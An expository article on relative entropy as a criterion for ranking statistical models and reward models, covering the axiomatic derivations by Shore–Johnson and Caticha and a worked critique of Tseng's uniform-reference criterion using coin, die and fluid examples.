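# Relative entropy as a criterion for ranking learned models and reward models

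## Relative entropy and the things to be ranked

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, extending ideas from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Most machine learning researchers know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Statisticians use it to compare fitted models, physicists use it to choose among approximations, and engineers who train language models use it to keep a model from drifting far from its starting point.

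Relative entropy is commonly used to rank models. Someone computes it for each of several candidates and keeps the one with the best value. Researchers have given quite different reasons for trusting that value, and these reasons do not always lead to the same choice. Most of the reasons also predate the models that people now want to rank, which are neural networks with billions of parameters and the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training.

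### Entropy, relative entropy and log loss

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The distribution over its outcomes is a pair of numbers, 0.7 and 0.3. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), defined the entropy of a distribution p as

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the average, under p, of minus the log-probability of what happens. A near-certain outcome contributes almost nothing to this average each time it occurs and a rare one contributes a lot, so entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes it peaks at log n, when all of them are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, base-2 logarithms in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The 70% coin has an entropy of 0.611 nats, a fair coin 0.693.

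Shannon also proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, satisfies three plausible requirements for a measure of uncertainty. He wrote that the theory did not need this theorem and that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications. His remark is also useful to remember when reading similar theorems about relative entropy.

Relative entropy takes two distributions over the same outcomes:

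D(p || q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The relative entropy of a distribution p with respect to a distribution q is the average, under p, of the log of the ratio of p to q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

Suppose three people propose models of the coin, with chances of heads of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99. The truth is the first argument of the relative entropy and the model is the second. For the fair-coin model, the relative entropy is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532, or 0.082 nats. For the correct model it is 0, and for the 0.99 model it is −0.2426 + 1.0204, or 0.778 nats. The 0.99 model misses the true chance of heads by 0.29 and the fair-coin model misses it by 0.20, but the 0.99 model's relative entropy is more than nine times as large. It is so large because tails comes up 30% of the time and the 0.99 model gives it a probability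 of only 1%.

In practice people rarely compute D(truth || model) directly, because they do not know the truth. They compute the log loss: the average of minus the log-probability that a model gives to what happened. (Machine learning calls this "cross-entropy".) Over a long run of flips the three models have log losses of 0.693, 0.611 and 1.389 nats. Subtract the coin's own entropy, 0.611, and the relative entropies come back: 0.082, 0 and 0.778. In general

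long-run log loss = H(truth) + D(truth || model),

and since H(truth) is the same for every candidate, ranking by long-run log loss and ranking by D(truth || model) give the same order. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how engineers adapt language models after their initial training, uses exactly this step to show that fitting a model to example texts minimises a relative entropy.

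The web page *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* gives a more concrete interpretation, in which D(truth || model) is the expected extra message length per observation when someone encodes the data with a code built for the model rather than for the truth. For a thousand flips of the 70% coin, the expected excess is about 119 bits with a code built for the fair-coin model and about 1,122 bits with one built for the 0.99 model.

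### Order matters, and so do zeros

Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the arguments changes the value. For the 0.99 model, D(truth || model) is 0.778 nats, but D(model || truth) is only 0.309. The swapped version weights each outcome by the model's own probability, which is only 0.01 for tails, so the model's worst mistake has little effect on the total.

Sarkis and Zanasi (2026), in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy*, state that D(p || q) is infinite exactly when some outcome has positive probability under p and zero probability under q. If a model gives heads a probability of 1, D(truth || model) is therefore infinite, because the coin sometimes lands tails. With the arguments swapped, the value is only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.357 nats. This matches how evidence works, since a single tail refutes the always-heads model but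 no run of heads, however long, can refute the 70% model. It is awkward for rankings, because an otherwise excellent candidate that assigns zero probability to one possible outcome ranks last, tied with every other candidate with the same kind of error.

Both orders are used in training language models. As Lambert explains, fitting a model to a fixed set of texts minimises D(target || model), which penalises the model for leaving out anything the target distribution contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (training by reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model) minimises D(model || target), where the target is now the best policy under that reward and penalty. This divergence penalises the model for producing responses that the target does not, so a model can do fairly well by covering only one part of the target.

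These names are used inconsistently. Shannon used "relative entropy" for the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest entropy it could have. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information* uses it for minus D, so a larger value means the distributions are closer. John Shore and Rodney Johnson, whose theorem is the best-known axiomatic argument in this area, called D itself "cross-entropy", which in machine learning now means log loss. Below, relative entropy always means D(p || q) as defined above, with its positive sign.

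### Parameters, likelihood, priors and Fisher information

A coin model has one parameter, or adjustable number, which is its chance of heads. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and once training has fixed them all, the network is a particular rule for assigning probabilities.

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability it gives to the observed data. If ten flips produce seven heads and three tails in a particular order, the likelihood of 0.7 is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. For 0.5 it is about 0.00098, and for 0.99 it is just under one in a million. Dividing minus the logarithm of each likelihood by ten gives the three log losses from before. The match is exact because 70% of the flips in this sample are heads. The parameter value with the highest likelihood is therefore also the one with the lowest log loss on the same data.

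A prior is a distribution that someone holds before new information arrives. The word can refer to a belief about outcomes or a belief about parameters. For a coin, a prior over outcomes is a belief about the next flip, such as heads with probability 0.4. A prior over parameters is a belief about the coin itself, such as the belief that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over a prior over parameters gives a prior over outcomes (in this example, heads with probability 0.5), but the prior over parameters can't be recovered from that average, because many different beliefs about the coin share it. Someone who is certain the coin is fair and someone who finds every chance of heads equally plausible will bet the same way on the first flip, but they can bet very differently on the hundredth, after seeing the first 99.

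Fisher information measures how well data can distinguish a parameter value from nearby values. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood as the parameter changes. For one flip of a coin with chance of heads θ, it equals 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is about 4.8 at θ = 0.7. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that the information from independent flips adds up, and that the total is the reciprocal of the variance of the observed frequency of heads. For a hundred flips at θ = 0.7, the total is about 476, so the observed frequency will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.05.

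Fisher information also approximates relative entropy locally: if two parameter values differ by a small amount δ, the relative entropy between their distributions is roughly half the Fisher information times δ². With several parameters, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, which has no inverse when some combination of parameters can change without altering any of the model's probabilities. For example, if a coin model has parameters a and b and its chance of heads is a + b, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves that chance unchanged, so no data can distinguish the two settings.

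### Distributions and scoring functions

From here on, a candidate model is one of a finite list of trained models, treated as a probability distribution over outcomes. The three coin models qualify, and so does a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for every complete response to a prompt.

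A reward model is a different sort of object. In the usual construction that Lambert describes, engineers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that for a prompt and a response it returns a single number. They then fit it to human comparisons by means of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

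and rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 give it the same 73%, because only the difference counts.

A reward model's scores can be negative, do not add up to one, and have an arbitrary zero point, so they are not probabilities. Computing the relative entropy between two reward models requires first converting their scores into distributions. One way is the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the scores of two responses into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The standard training loss for a reward model is the log loss on those probabilities. Another way is to use the induced policy, the distribution over whole responses that would be optimal for a language model trained on those scores under a KL penalty. The two conversions may rank the same set of reward models differently.

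### The missing distribution

Even when the models are all probability distributions, ranking them by relative entropy requires specifying which distribution to compare them with, which of the two comes first, and whether a small or large value is good. The fixed distribution that every candidate is compared with is the reference distribution, and three choices of it matter here.

A model can be ranked by its relative entropy to a prior over outcomes, D(model || prior), where smaller is better. The rationale is that new information should change a person's beliefs no more than necessary. Shore and Johnson's theorem supports this rule for updating. The rule changes beliefs only when the new information rules out the prior, since otherwise the prior itself ranks first with a value of zero.

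A model can be compared with the true distribution by computing D(truth || model), where a smaller value is better. The coin example used this comparison. The true distribution is unknown, so the comparison has to be estimated from data, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the best-known way to do this.

The reference distribution can also be uniform. In *Entropic criterion for model selection*, Tseng (2006) objected that conventional methods, including Bayesian ones, require prior information that is hard to get or that people invent to suit their needs. He proposed ranking candidates by their relative entropy to the uniform distribution, with larger values ranked higher, because he argued that a model farther from uniform carries more relevant information about the real system. For n outcomes, D(model || uniform) equals log n − H(model), so the top-ranked candidate is the one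 with the lowest entropy.

The coin shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the values in nats, and its first column uses a prior that assigns heads a probability of 0.4.

| Candidate's chance of heads | Model relative to prior | Truth relative to model | Model relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.778 | 0.637 |
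| Winner | 0.5 (smallest) | 0.7 (smallest) | 0.99 (largest) |

Each rule picks a different winner from the same three candidates. The comparison is a little unfair to Tseng, who tested his rule on approximations that physicists had already built to describe a real fluid, not on an arbitrary 0.99 model. But the formula has no term for whether a candidate is well justified, so unjustified candidates can only be excluded by the people who draw up the list.

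### Four views

There are four views on how to complete the instruction. The first is that a person who learns something new should adopt the distribution with the smallest relative entropy to their prior, because any other rule leads to inconsistent results. The second, Tseng's, is that axioms similar to those behind the first view can rank finished models without a prior, by their distance from the uniform distribution. The third, held mostly by statisticians in the AIC tradition, is that the best model is the one closest to the truth, and that the main difficulty is estimating that closeness from limited data. The fourth is that models should be ranked by their evidence, the probability a model class gives the data when averaged over its parameters with a prior, or equivalently by how short a code for the data the class allows.

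What divides them is where the reference distribution comes from, and in particular whether anyone can rank models without first choosing a prior.

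## The view that consistency axioms single out relative entropy

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, the physicist Edwin Jaynes asked what probability each face of a die should get on the next throw if all we know is that the die has averaged 4.5 over many throws. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* repeats his question. A fair die averages 3.5, so this one is probably loaded, but infinitely many distributions have a mean of 4.5. For example, the die might land only on 4 and 5, half the time each, or it might land on 6 half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time.

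Jaynes had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1957, which was to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the information. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quote his reason, that this distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives much the same reason, that it commits a person least on whatever the evidence leaves open. Jaynes had physics in mind at first. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he showed that statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and pressure by the behaviour of huge numbers of particles, can be read as a branch of statistical inference.

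In a 1959 book, Solomon Kullback gave a version for people who already hold a prior over outcomes. His rule is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the new information, the one with the smallest relative entropy to that prior. When the prior is uniform, Kullback's rule and Jaynes's rule pick the same distribution, because relative entropy to the uniform distribution over n outcomes is log n minus the entropy.

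### Axioms for a method

Both rules worked well in many fields, but neither came with a proof that other rules were wrong. Their defenders usually relied on theorems like Shannon's, which show that only entropy meets certain requirements for a measure of uncertainty. But Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, asks what is wrong with the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, and someone who accepts entropy as the right measure may still wonder why they should maximise it after learning something.

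Shore and Johnson closed the gap with axioms, published in 1980, that describe a method of inference, meaning a procedure that takes a prior and some new information and returns a new distribution. The axioms do not mention any measure of information. Shore and Johnson followed Richard Cox, who had derived the ordinary rules of probability from the requirement that reasoning be consistent. All four of Shore and Johnson's axioms rest on the principle that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer.

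The new information must give the expected value of some quantity, or bounds on that value, as the die's average does. The set of distributions that fit such information is always convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Shore and Johnson also assume that the method minimises some function H(q, p) over this set, where p is the prior and q is a candidate distribution. The axioms have to determine H.

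1. **Uniqueness.** A given prior and given information lead to one answer.
2. **Coordinate invariance.** The answer does not depend on how people label the outcomes. If one person describes a square by the length of its side and another by its area, they should end up with the same beliefs about the square.
3. **System independence.** Someone with separate information about two independent systems can update each one alone, or both together, and get the same answer.
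4. **Subset independence.** Someone with separate information about different groups of outcomes can update the probabilities within each group alone, or update the whole distribution at once, and get the same answer. News about how often a die shows 6 when it lands high should not alter the relative chances of 1, 2 and 3.

These axioms are all hard to object to on first reading, which is a large part of the view's appeal. Someone who rejects the third, for instance, has to accept that learning about a coin in London can change their view of how that coin is related to one in Tokyo.

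### From the axioms to the logarithm

Shore and Johnson prove that relative entropy is the only choice of H that satisfies these axioms, apart from functions that always have their minimum in the same place. Caticha proves the same result from closely related axioms, and some of his steps are easier to follow.

Subset independence comes first. Split the faces of a die into low (1 to 3) and high (4 to 6). Fix the total probability of each group, and add one constraint within each, such as the average score when the die lands high. At a minimum that respects these constraints, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for every low face i,

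∂H/∂qᵢ = λ + μaᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the face's coefficient in the low group's constraint, and λ and μ are constants chosen to satisfy that group's constraints. The high faces have a similar equation with their own constants. If the slope of H for face 2 depended on the probability of face 5, new information about the high faces would shift the probabilities among the low ones, which the axiom forbids. The same argument applies to every way of splitting the faces, so the slope for each face can depend only on that face's own probability and on fixed features of the problem, such as the prior. H is therefore a sum with a separate term for each outcome, or an integral if the outcomes form a continuum.

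Coordinate invariance restricts the form of each term. With continuous outcomes, p and q are densities, whose values depend on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres divides a density over lengths by 100, and other coordinate changes stretch one region and leave the rest unchanged. The answer must be the same under all these changes, so the slope of each term can't depend on the outcome's position or on the value of either density alone. It can depend on the ratio q/p, because stretching changes both densities by the same factor. The slope is therefore u(q/p) for some function u that is still unknown.

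System independence determines u. Take two systems with independent priors p₁ and p₂, and suppose that updating each one alone gives q₁ and q₂. The axiom says that updating them together must give the product q₁q₂. Write r₁ for q₁/p₁, r₂ for q₂/p₂, and s for r₁r₂. In the joint problem, the constraints on the first system contribute a term that depends only on its state x₁, and the constraints on the second contribute one that depends only on x₂, so

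u(r₁r₂) = λ₁(x₁) + λ₂(x₂).

A function of a product has to equal a sum, which is what logarithms do. To see that nothing else will work, differentiate both sides with respect to x₁ and then x₂. The right side becomes zero. The left side becomes the slopes of r₁ and r₂ multiplied by u′(s) + s u″(s), and since those slopes are generally not zero,

u′(s) + s u″(s) = 0.

The left side is the derivative of s u′(s), so s u′(s) is a constant, A. Hence u′(s) = A/s and u(s) = A log s + B. Integrating this slope with respect to q gives A q log(q/p), plus a multiple of q, plus terms that do not contain q. Because every q sums to one, the extra terms have the same total for every candidate and do not affect the choice. This leaves A times D(q || p), where A is positive because the method minimises.

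The other three axioms compare answers, so they rely on the uniqueness axiom, which says that each problem has only one. Shore and Johnson also check the converse, that minimising relative entropy satisfies all four axioms. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink later argued that the same axioms, under a different mathematical formulation, also allow other entropies.

An update rule that uses squared differences instead of relative entropy's logarithm can make independent quantities dependent without any evidence of a link. Suppose a person thinks two coins are fair and independent, so that each of the four joint outcomes has a probability of 0.25, and then learns that each coin lands heads 70% of the time. If they choose the new distribution with the smallest sum of squared differences from the old one, two heads has a probability of 0.45, each mixed outcome 0.25, and two tails 0.05. The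 second coin then has a 64% chance of heads if the first lands heads, but an 83% chance if the first lands tails. Minimising relative entropy gives 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which keeps the coins independent.

### The die with three priors

For the die, the logarithm leads to a simple recipe. Setting A log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + B equal to λ + μi, where i is the number of spots, and solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ xⁱ / Z.

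We multiply each prior probability by a power of some number x and divide by Z so that the results add up to one. We then find the x that makes the mean 4.5. With a uniform prior, x is about 1.449, so each face is about 45% more likely than the next lower face.

The table adds two other priors. One favours the middle faces, perhaps because the owner has seen dice shaved so that they tend to land on 3 and 4. The other assigns half of the probability to a 6.

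| Face | Uniform prior | Updated | Middle-heavy prior | Updated | Six-heavy prior | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
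| Relative entropy to prior (nats) | | 0.178 | | 0.276 | | 0 |

The uniform and middle-heavy priors both have a mean of 3.5, but after both are updated on the fact that the mean is 4.5, the probability of rolling a 4 is 0.165 under the first and 0.298 under the second. The six-heavy prior, which gives each face from 1 to 5 a probability of 0.1, already has a mean of 4.5, so the same fact leaves it unchanged.

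The rule treats 4.5 as the exact mean of the distribution and does not use the number of throws, so a report based on two throws has the same effect as one based on two million. Shore and Johnson also allow constraints stated as bounds, so someone who trusts the report less can use a bound such as a mean of at least 4, but the rule does not determine how loose the bound should be.

### A derivation with no prior

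Shore and Johnson also derive Jaynes's rule directly, for a finite list of outcomes. The axioms in this derivation include no prior, so the method takes only the new information and returns a distribution. Because the outcomes are discrete, permutation invariance replaces coordinate invariance, which requires that reordering the outcomes should only reorder their probabilities.

The proof is similar to the previous one. Subset independence again makes H a sum with one term per outcome, and permutation invariance makes every term the same function of its probability. System independence requires the joint answer for two systems to be the product of the separate answers. Since there is no prior to divide by, s is now the product of the two probabilities, but the equation is still u′(s) + s u″(s) = 0. The solution is again a logarithm, so H is a multiple of Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, and minimising it means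 maximising entropy.

For the die, this derivation gives the same probabilities as the uniform prior and can't give those from the other priors. Shore and Johnson also obtain the rule by putting a uniform prior into their general theorem, and permutation invariance does presuppose that nobody has a reason to distinguish the outcomes before learning the constraints. Still, the derivation matters to anyone who hopes to rank distributions without a prior, because none of its axioms requires one.

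### Ranking by preference

Shore and Johnson assume that a method of updating minimises something. John Skilling supplied a reason, which Caticha (2021) adopts as the basis of his own account in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*. Skilling's idea is to choose a distribution by ranking all the candidates in order of preference and taking the top one. Any sensible ranking is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Giving each candidate a number, with higher numbers for preferred candidates, produces such a ranking. Caticha calls this number the entropy of the candidate relative to the prior. It turns out to be minus the relative entropy, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising relative entropy, as Shore and Johnson do.

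Skilling also had a strategy for finding the formula. A general ranking, if one exists, must give the right result in easy cases where people already know which distribution they prefer, and enough of these cases may rule out all but one formula. He applied the strategy to positive quantities in general, such as the brightness of each point in an image. Caticha thought this wider scope made the axioms harder to justify, and he applied the strategy instead to updating probabilities, the problem Shore and Johnson had posed.

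Caticha's easy cases all come from what he calls the principle of minimal updating, which is that people should change their beliefs only as far as new information requires. He thinks that specifying which beliefs should stay the same makes the method more objective, since there are many ways to change a belief but only one way to keep it. In 2003 he based three axioms on this principle: locality (which plays the role of subset independence), coordinate invariance and the independence of subsystems. By 2021 he needed only two. The first is that information about one group of outcomes should not affect probabilities conditional on another group. The second is that if a person believes two systems to be independent, news about one should not affect beliefs about the other. Coordinate invariance then follows from the result.

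Caticha does not claim that consistency requires his criteria. The two systems may be correlated, and then a person who keeps treating them as independent will be wrong. He argues that the prior is the only evidence they have on the matter, so they have no reason to drop it. He says that he is designing a tool, and that he chooses relative entropy because every other formula fails to do what he designed the tool to do. This is more modest than Shore and Johnson's claim and probably easier to defend, but it persuades only people who want a tool for changing their minds as little as possible. In 2003 he conceded that a different choice of easy cases leads to a different entropy, and concluded that no single general theory of inductive inference exists. But his 2021 review presents relative entropy as the one universal tool for updating.

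### Bayes' rule as a special case

Caticha changed his mind about Bayes' rule as well. In 2003 he held that Bayes' rule was for data and entropy was for constraints, and that the two agreed in the special cases where both applied. The 2021 review derives Bayes' rule by minimising relative entropy, and credits an earlier derivation to Williams.

The update starts from a joint prior over the parameter and the data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of heads. Before the flip, the joint prior gives "fair and heads" a probability of 0.25, "fair and tails" 0.25, "biased and heads" 0.35 and "biased and tails" 0.15. The coin lands heads, which constrains the new distribution to give heads a probability of 1. Many distributions satisfy this constraint, including one that gives the fair coin a probability of 1. The one with the smallest relative entropy to the joint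 prior keeps "fair and heads" and "biased and heads" in their old ratio of 0.25 to 0.35, so the probability that the coin is fair becomes 0.417, the same as under Bayes' rule.

The method also covers cases where the data are uncertain. If the light was poor and the observer settles on a 90% chance that the flip was heads, the constraint sets the probability of heads to 0.9 instead of 1. Minimizing relative entropy then keeps the old proportions within heads and within tails, so the probability that the coin is fair is 0.9 × 0.417 + 0.1 × 0.625, or 0.4375. Supporters of the axiomatic view consider this result important because it means that a Bayesian who adopts their rule gives up nothing and can also handle information that does not come as a definite observation.

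### How much better is the winner?

A ranking also says something about the candidates that lose. Caticha applies his method a second time, now to the question of which distribution in a family is the right one, and finds that each candidate deserves a weight proportional to the exponential of its entropy relative to the prior. (With continuous parameters, this weight is a density per unit of volume, and Fisher information supplies the measure of volume.)

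For a single throw of the die, the preference for the winning distribution can be slight. Under a uniform prior, its relative entropy is 0.178 nats, while the six-heavy distribution, which also has a mean of 4.5, has 0.294. The winning distribution's weight is therefore only about 1.12 times that of the six-heavy one. Over a hundred independent throws, the differences in relative entropy add up, and the ratio of the weights rises to about 100,000. This is why physicists, who deal with enormous numbers of particles, can usually ignore every other distribution. When the preference is slight, Caticha recommends averaging over the candidates by weight, because picking only the top one would discard others that are nearly as good.

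The order still depends on the prior. Someone who starts from the six-heavy prior gives the six-heavy distribution a relative entropy of 0 and the distribution that ranks first under the uniform prior 0.130, so their order reverses. Caticha accepts this, and in his account a distribution has a rank only relative to what someone believed before.

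## The claim that entropy can rank models with no prior

Tseng wanted a ranking that did not depend on anyone's earlier beliefs. He had worked with Caticha on approximations in physics, and his 2006 paper borrows Caticha's axioms. In the abstract, he claims that relative entropy is the unique criterion for choosing among models and that it needs no prior information. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because relative entropy always compares a model with a second distribution that someone has to supply.

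### The complaint about priors

Tseng's complaint that people invent priors to suit their needs has some force, because the choice of prior can change which model ranks higher. Bayesians usually compare two models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the models give to the data, after averaging each model over a prior on its parameters. The earlier sample of seven heads and three tails can be used to compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias. If the prior treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for the second coin, the Bayes factor favours the fair coin by about 1.29 to 1. If someone narrows that prior to the range from 0.5 to 1, the same ten flips favour the second coin by about 1.38 to 1.

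He also objected to a method from Dupuis and Robert (2003), in *Variable selection in qualitative models via an entropic explanatory power*. They start from a full model that uses every available variable and measure the relative entropy between it and smaller models that use only some of them. The full model still needs a prior, although the smaller models don't, because their parameters are chosen to bring them as close as possible to the full model. Tseng and Chen, in *On data analysis and variable selection*, add that people set the cutoff for an acceptable distance largely by experience, and that the method has no full model to compare with when nobody has measured a complete set of variables.

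### From the truth to the uniform distribution

The borrowed axioms (locality, coordinate invariance and consistency for independent subsystems) lead to the score

S(p) = −Σ p(x) log( p(x) / m(x) ),

where a higher score means a more preferred model. This is minus the relative entropy of the model to some reference distribution m, which the axioms have yet to identify.

For updating beliefs, Caticha identifies m with the prior, because a person who learns nothing should keep their beliefs. In *Maximum Entropy and the Variational Method in Statistical Mechanics*, Tseng and Caticha had already given a parallel argument for choosing approximations. If the exact distribution is one of the candidates, it should rank first, since nothing approximates it better. So m must be the exact distribution.

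In 2006 Tseng also starts with the true distribution as the reference and treats the closest model as the best. But because the true distribution is usually intractable, he replaces it with a uniform distribution, arguing that a model farther from uniform carries more information. The best model is now the one with the lowest score, and therefore the lowest entropy.

This step changes both the reference and the direction of preference, and no axiom supports either change. It needs a further premise, that models farther from uniform are closer to the truth. Chen, Tseng and Dong (2007), in *New entropy-based method for variables selection and its application to the debris-flow*, state openly that ranking by low entropy gives the same order as ranking by closeness to the real distribution. In the preprint, *Variable selection based on entropic criterion and its application to the debris-flow*,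 they wrote only that it "should". Neither version offers a proof, and a general one seems unlikely, since a model can be far from uniform because it is well informed or because it is confidently wrong.

### The test on simple fluids

Tseng tried the rule on simple fluids such as argon, whose atoms attract each other at a distance and repel strongly up close. Physicists can write down the exact distribution over the atoms' positions, but they can't calculate with it, so they use simpler models. One of Tseng's three candidates is a mean-field model, in which each atom responds only to the average effect of the others. Another treats the atoms as hard spheres of a single diameter. The third averages over hard spheres of many diameters, which imitates the slightly soft surface of a real atom.

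Physicists already knew roughly how good the mean-field and hard-sphere models were. *Maximum Entropy approach to a Mean Field Theory for Fluids*, an earlier paper by Tseng and Caticha, states that denser fluids need a better family of models than the mean-field one. In later work on hard spheres, they found that averaging over diameters clearly improves on using a single diameter.

Tseng's rule puts the three models in the expected order, and he calls the results promising, but this is weaker support than it looks because a random ordering would be right one time in six. Tseng also divides the entropies of the two hard-sphere models by different numbers of atoms, one by N, the number in the whole sample, and the other by N_eff, the number near any one atom that affect the local structure. The averaged model needs N_eff because with N nearly all the weight falls on one diameter, which reduces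 it to the single-diameter model. In *Using Relative Entropy to Find Optimal Approximations*, Tseng and Caticha (2008) obtained N_eff by fitting the averaged model to the known behaviour of atoms at very short range, and the values ran from 38,000 to 62,000 depending on temperature and density. The two entropies therefore describe different amounts of fluid, and the smaller amount depends on a fit.

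A more serious problem is that the truth had already entered the test. In Tseng and Caticha's method, the hard-sphere diameter comes from a comparison with the exact distribution. We can see what happens without that help by letting Tseng's rule choose the diameter. If η is the fraction of the volume that the spheres fill, the standard approximation for hard spheres gives

entropy per atom, relative to uniform positions = −(4η − 3η²) / (1 − η)².

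At one of the densities that Tseng and Caticha studied, this is −1.43 nats for spheres 3.06 ångströms across, −2.33 for 3.41 ångströms and −4.00 for 3.75 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Lower is better under the rule, so bigger spheres always rank higher, up to the point where the fluid is about to freeze and the formula stops working. The density is the only property of argon in the formula.

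### What low entropy rewards

The score doesn't depend on data either, which is why the 0.99 coin ranked above the true 0.7 coin earlier. A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy and ranks above both, tied for first with a coin that always lands tails. A run of 700 heads and 300 tails would rule out both of these coins without changing their rank. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, would also improve its score, whether or not those tokens are any good.

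Tseng's preference is also the opposite of Jaynes's. For the die that averages 4.5, Jaynes's distribution has an entropy of 1.614 nats, the highest possible for that average. The distribution with the lowest entropy, 0.377 nats, has the die land on 5 seven times in eight and on 1 otherwise, which nobody would believe from the average alone.

Tseng could reply that Jaynes was filling gaps in a person's knowledge, whereas his own method ranks finished models. The ranking would then depend on who chose the models to compare, as it did with the coins.

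### Breaking the axioms

Switching to a uniform reference also removes the reasons for using relative entropy. The argument that identified m relied on the requirement that the truth rank first whenever it is a candidate. The coin example violates this requirement, because the truth is a candidate there but another candidate ranks above it.

The rule also fails the independence requirement. Suppose every candidate for a pair of coins gives each coin a 70% chance of heads. The candidate that treats the coins as independent has an entropy of 1.222 nats. A candidate in which the coins always match, with two heads 70% of the time and two tails 30% of the time, has an entropy of 0.611 nats, so it ranks higher. Someone who considered the coins separately would have no reason to link them. The rule works better if every candidate treats the coins as independent, since the entropies then add up.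 But the derivation of the logarithm requires the independent candidate to rank above the linked ones, and with the preference reversed, that candidate ranks last.

The clearest failure is of coordinate invariance. Imagine a square whose side is somewhere between 0 and 1 metre. Model A makes every side length x equally likely, so its density is 1. Model B makes every area equally likely, which gives a density of 2x over side lengths. The entropy of A is 0, and that of B is

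−∫ 2x ln(2x) dx = ½ − ln 2 = −0.193.

We can also describe the same square by its area, y = x². Model B then has density 1 and entropy 0, while model A has density 1/(2√y) and entropy ln 2 − 1, or about −0.307.

| | Entropy using side length | Entropy using area |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (all sides equally likely) | 0 | −0.307 |
| Model B (all areas equally likely) | −0.193 | 0 |
| Winner (lowest entropy) | B | A |

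The models have not changed, but their order has. Each loses in the coordinate where it happens to be uniform.

The problem is easily fixed by converting the reference along with the models. If the reference is uniform over side lengths, it has a density of 1/(2√y) over areas, and model B is 0.193 nats from it in either coordinate. But someone then has to justify making the reference uniform over sides rather than areas, which is the sort of choice Tseng hoped to avoid. Caticha warned in 2003, in the paper from which Tseng took his axioms, that writing entropy without a reference misleads people into thinking it depends on the model alone, when it also assumes a uniform prior. Physicists have a convention for fluids that gives equal probability to equal volumes of positions and momenta, which is a good choice for atoms but is also a prior.

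### When lower entropy does mean closer to the truth

Tseng's premise does hold for one important class of models. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, consider a scientist who measures the averages of certain features of a system and then builds the maximum-entropy model that matches them. The log-probability of such a model is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Since the model and the truth agree on the averages of those features, the average of minus the log-probability is the same under both. Under the model this average is the model's entropy, and under the truth it is the long-run log loss. Subtracting the entropy of the truth gives

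D(truth || model) = H(model) − H(truth).

The model with the lowest entropy is the closest to the truth. Jaynes and Tseng can both be right, because one can maximise entropy for each set of features and then choose the set whose resulting model has the lowest entropy.

Carcamo and colleagues illustrate this with three magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, that influence one another with different strengths. A scientist who can measure only one pairwise correlation should choose the pair with the strongest interaction. Working through their example gives entropies of 2.12, 2.52 and 2.57 bits for the three possible models and 1.64 bits for the true distribution. The models are therefore 0.48, 0.88 and 0.93 bits from the true distribution, in the same order as their entropies.

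The equation holds only if the measured averages are accurate, which excludes the 0.99 coin because its average is wrong. Each model must also be as random as its features allow. Adding features can never raise the entropy, so the comparison is fair only between feature sets of similar complexity. Hard-sphere models do not meet these conditions, because nobody builds them by matching measured averages of argon.

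### Later uses

The 2006 paper seems to have drawn little response. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists one citation of it, and the main later uses are by Tseng and his colleagues at National Central University in Taiwan.

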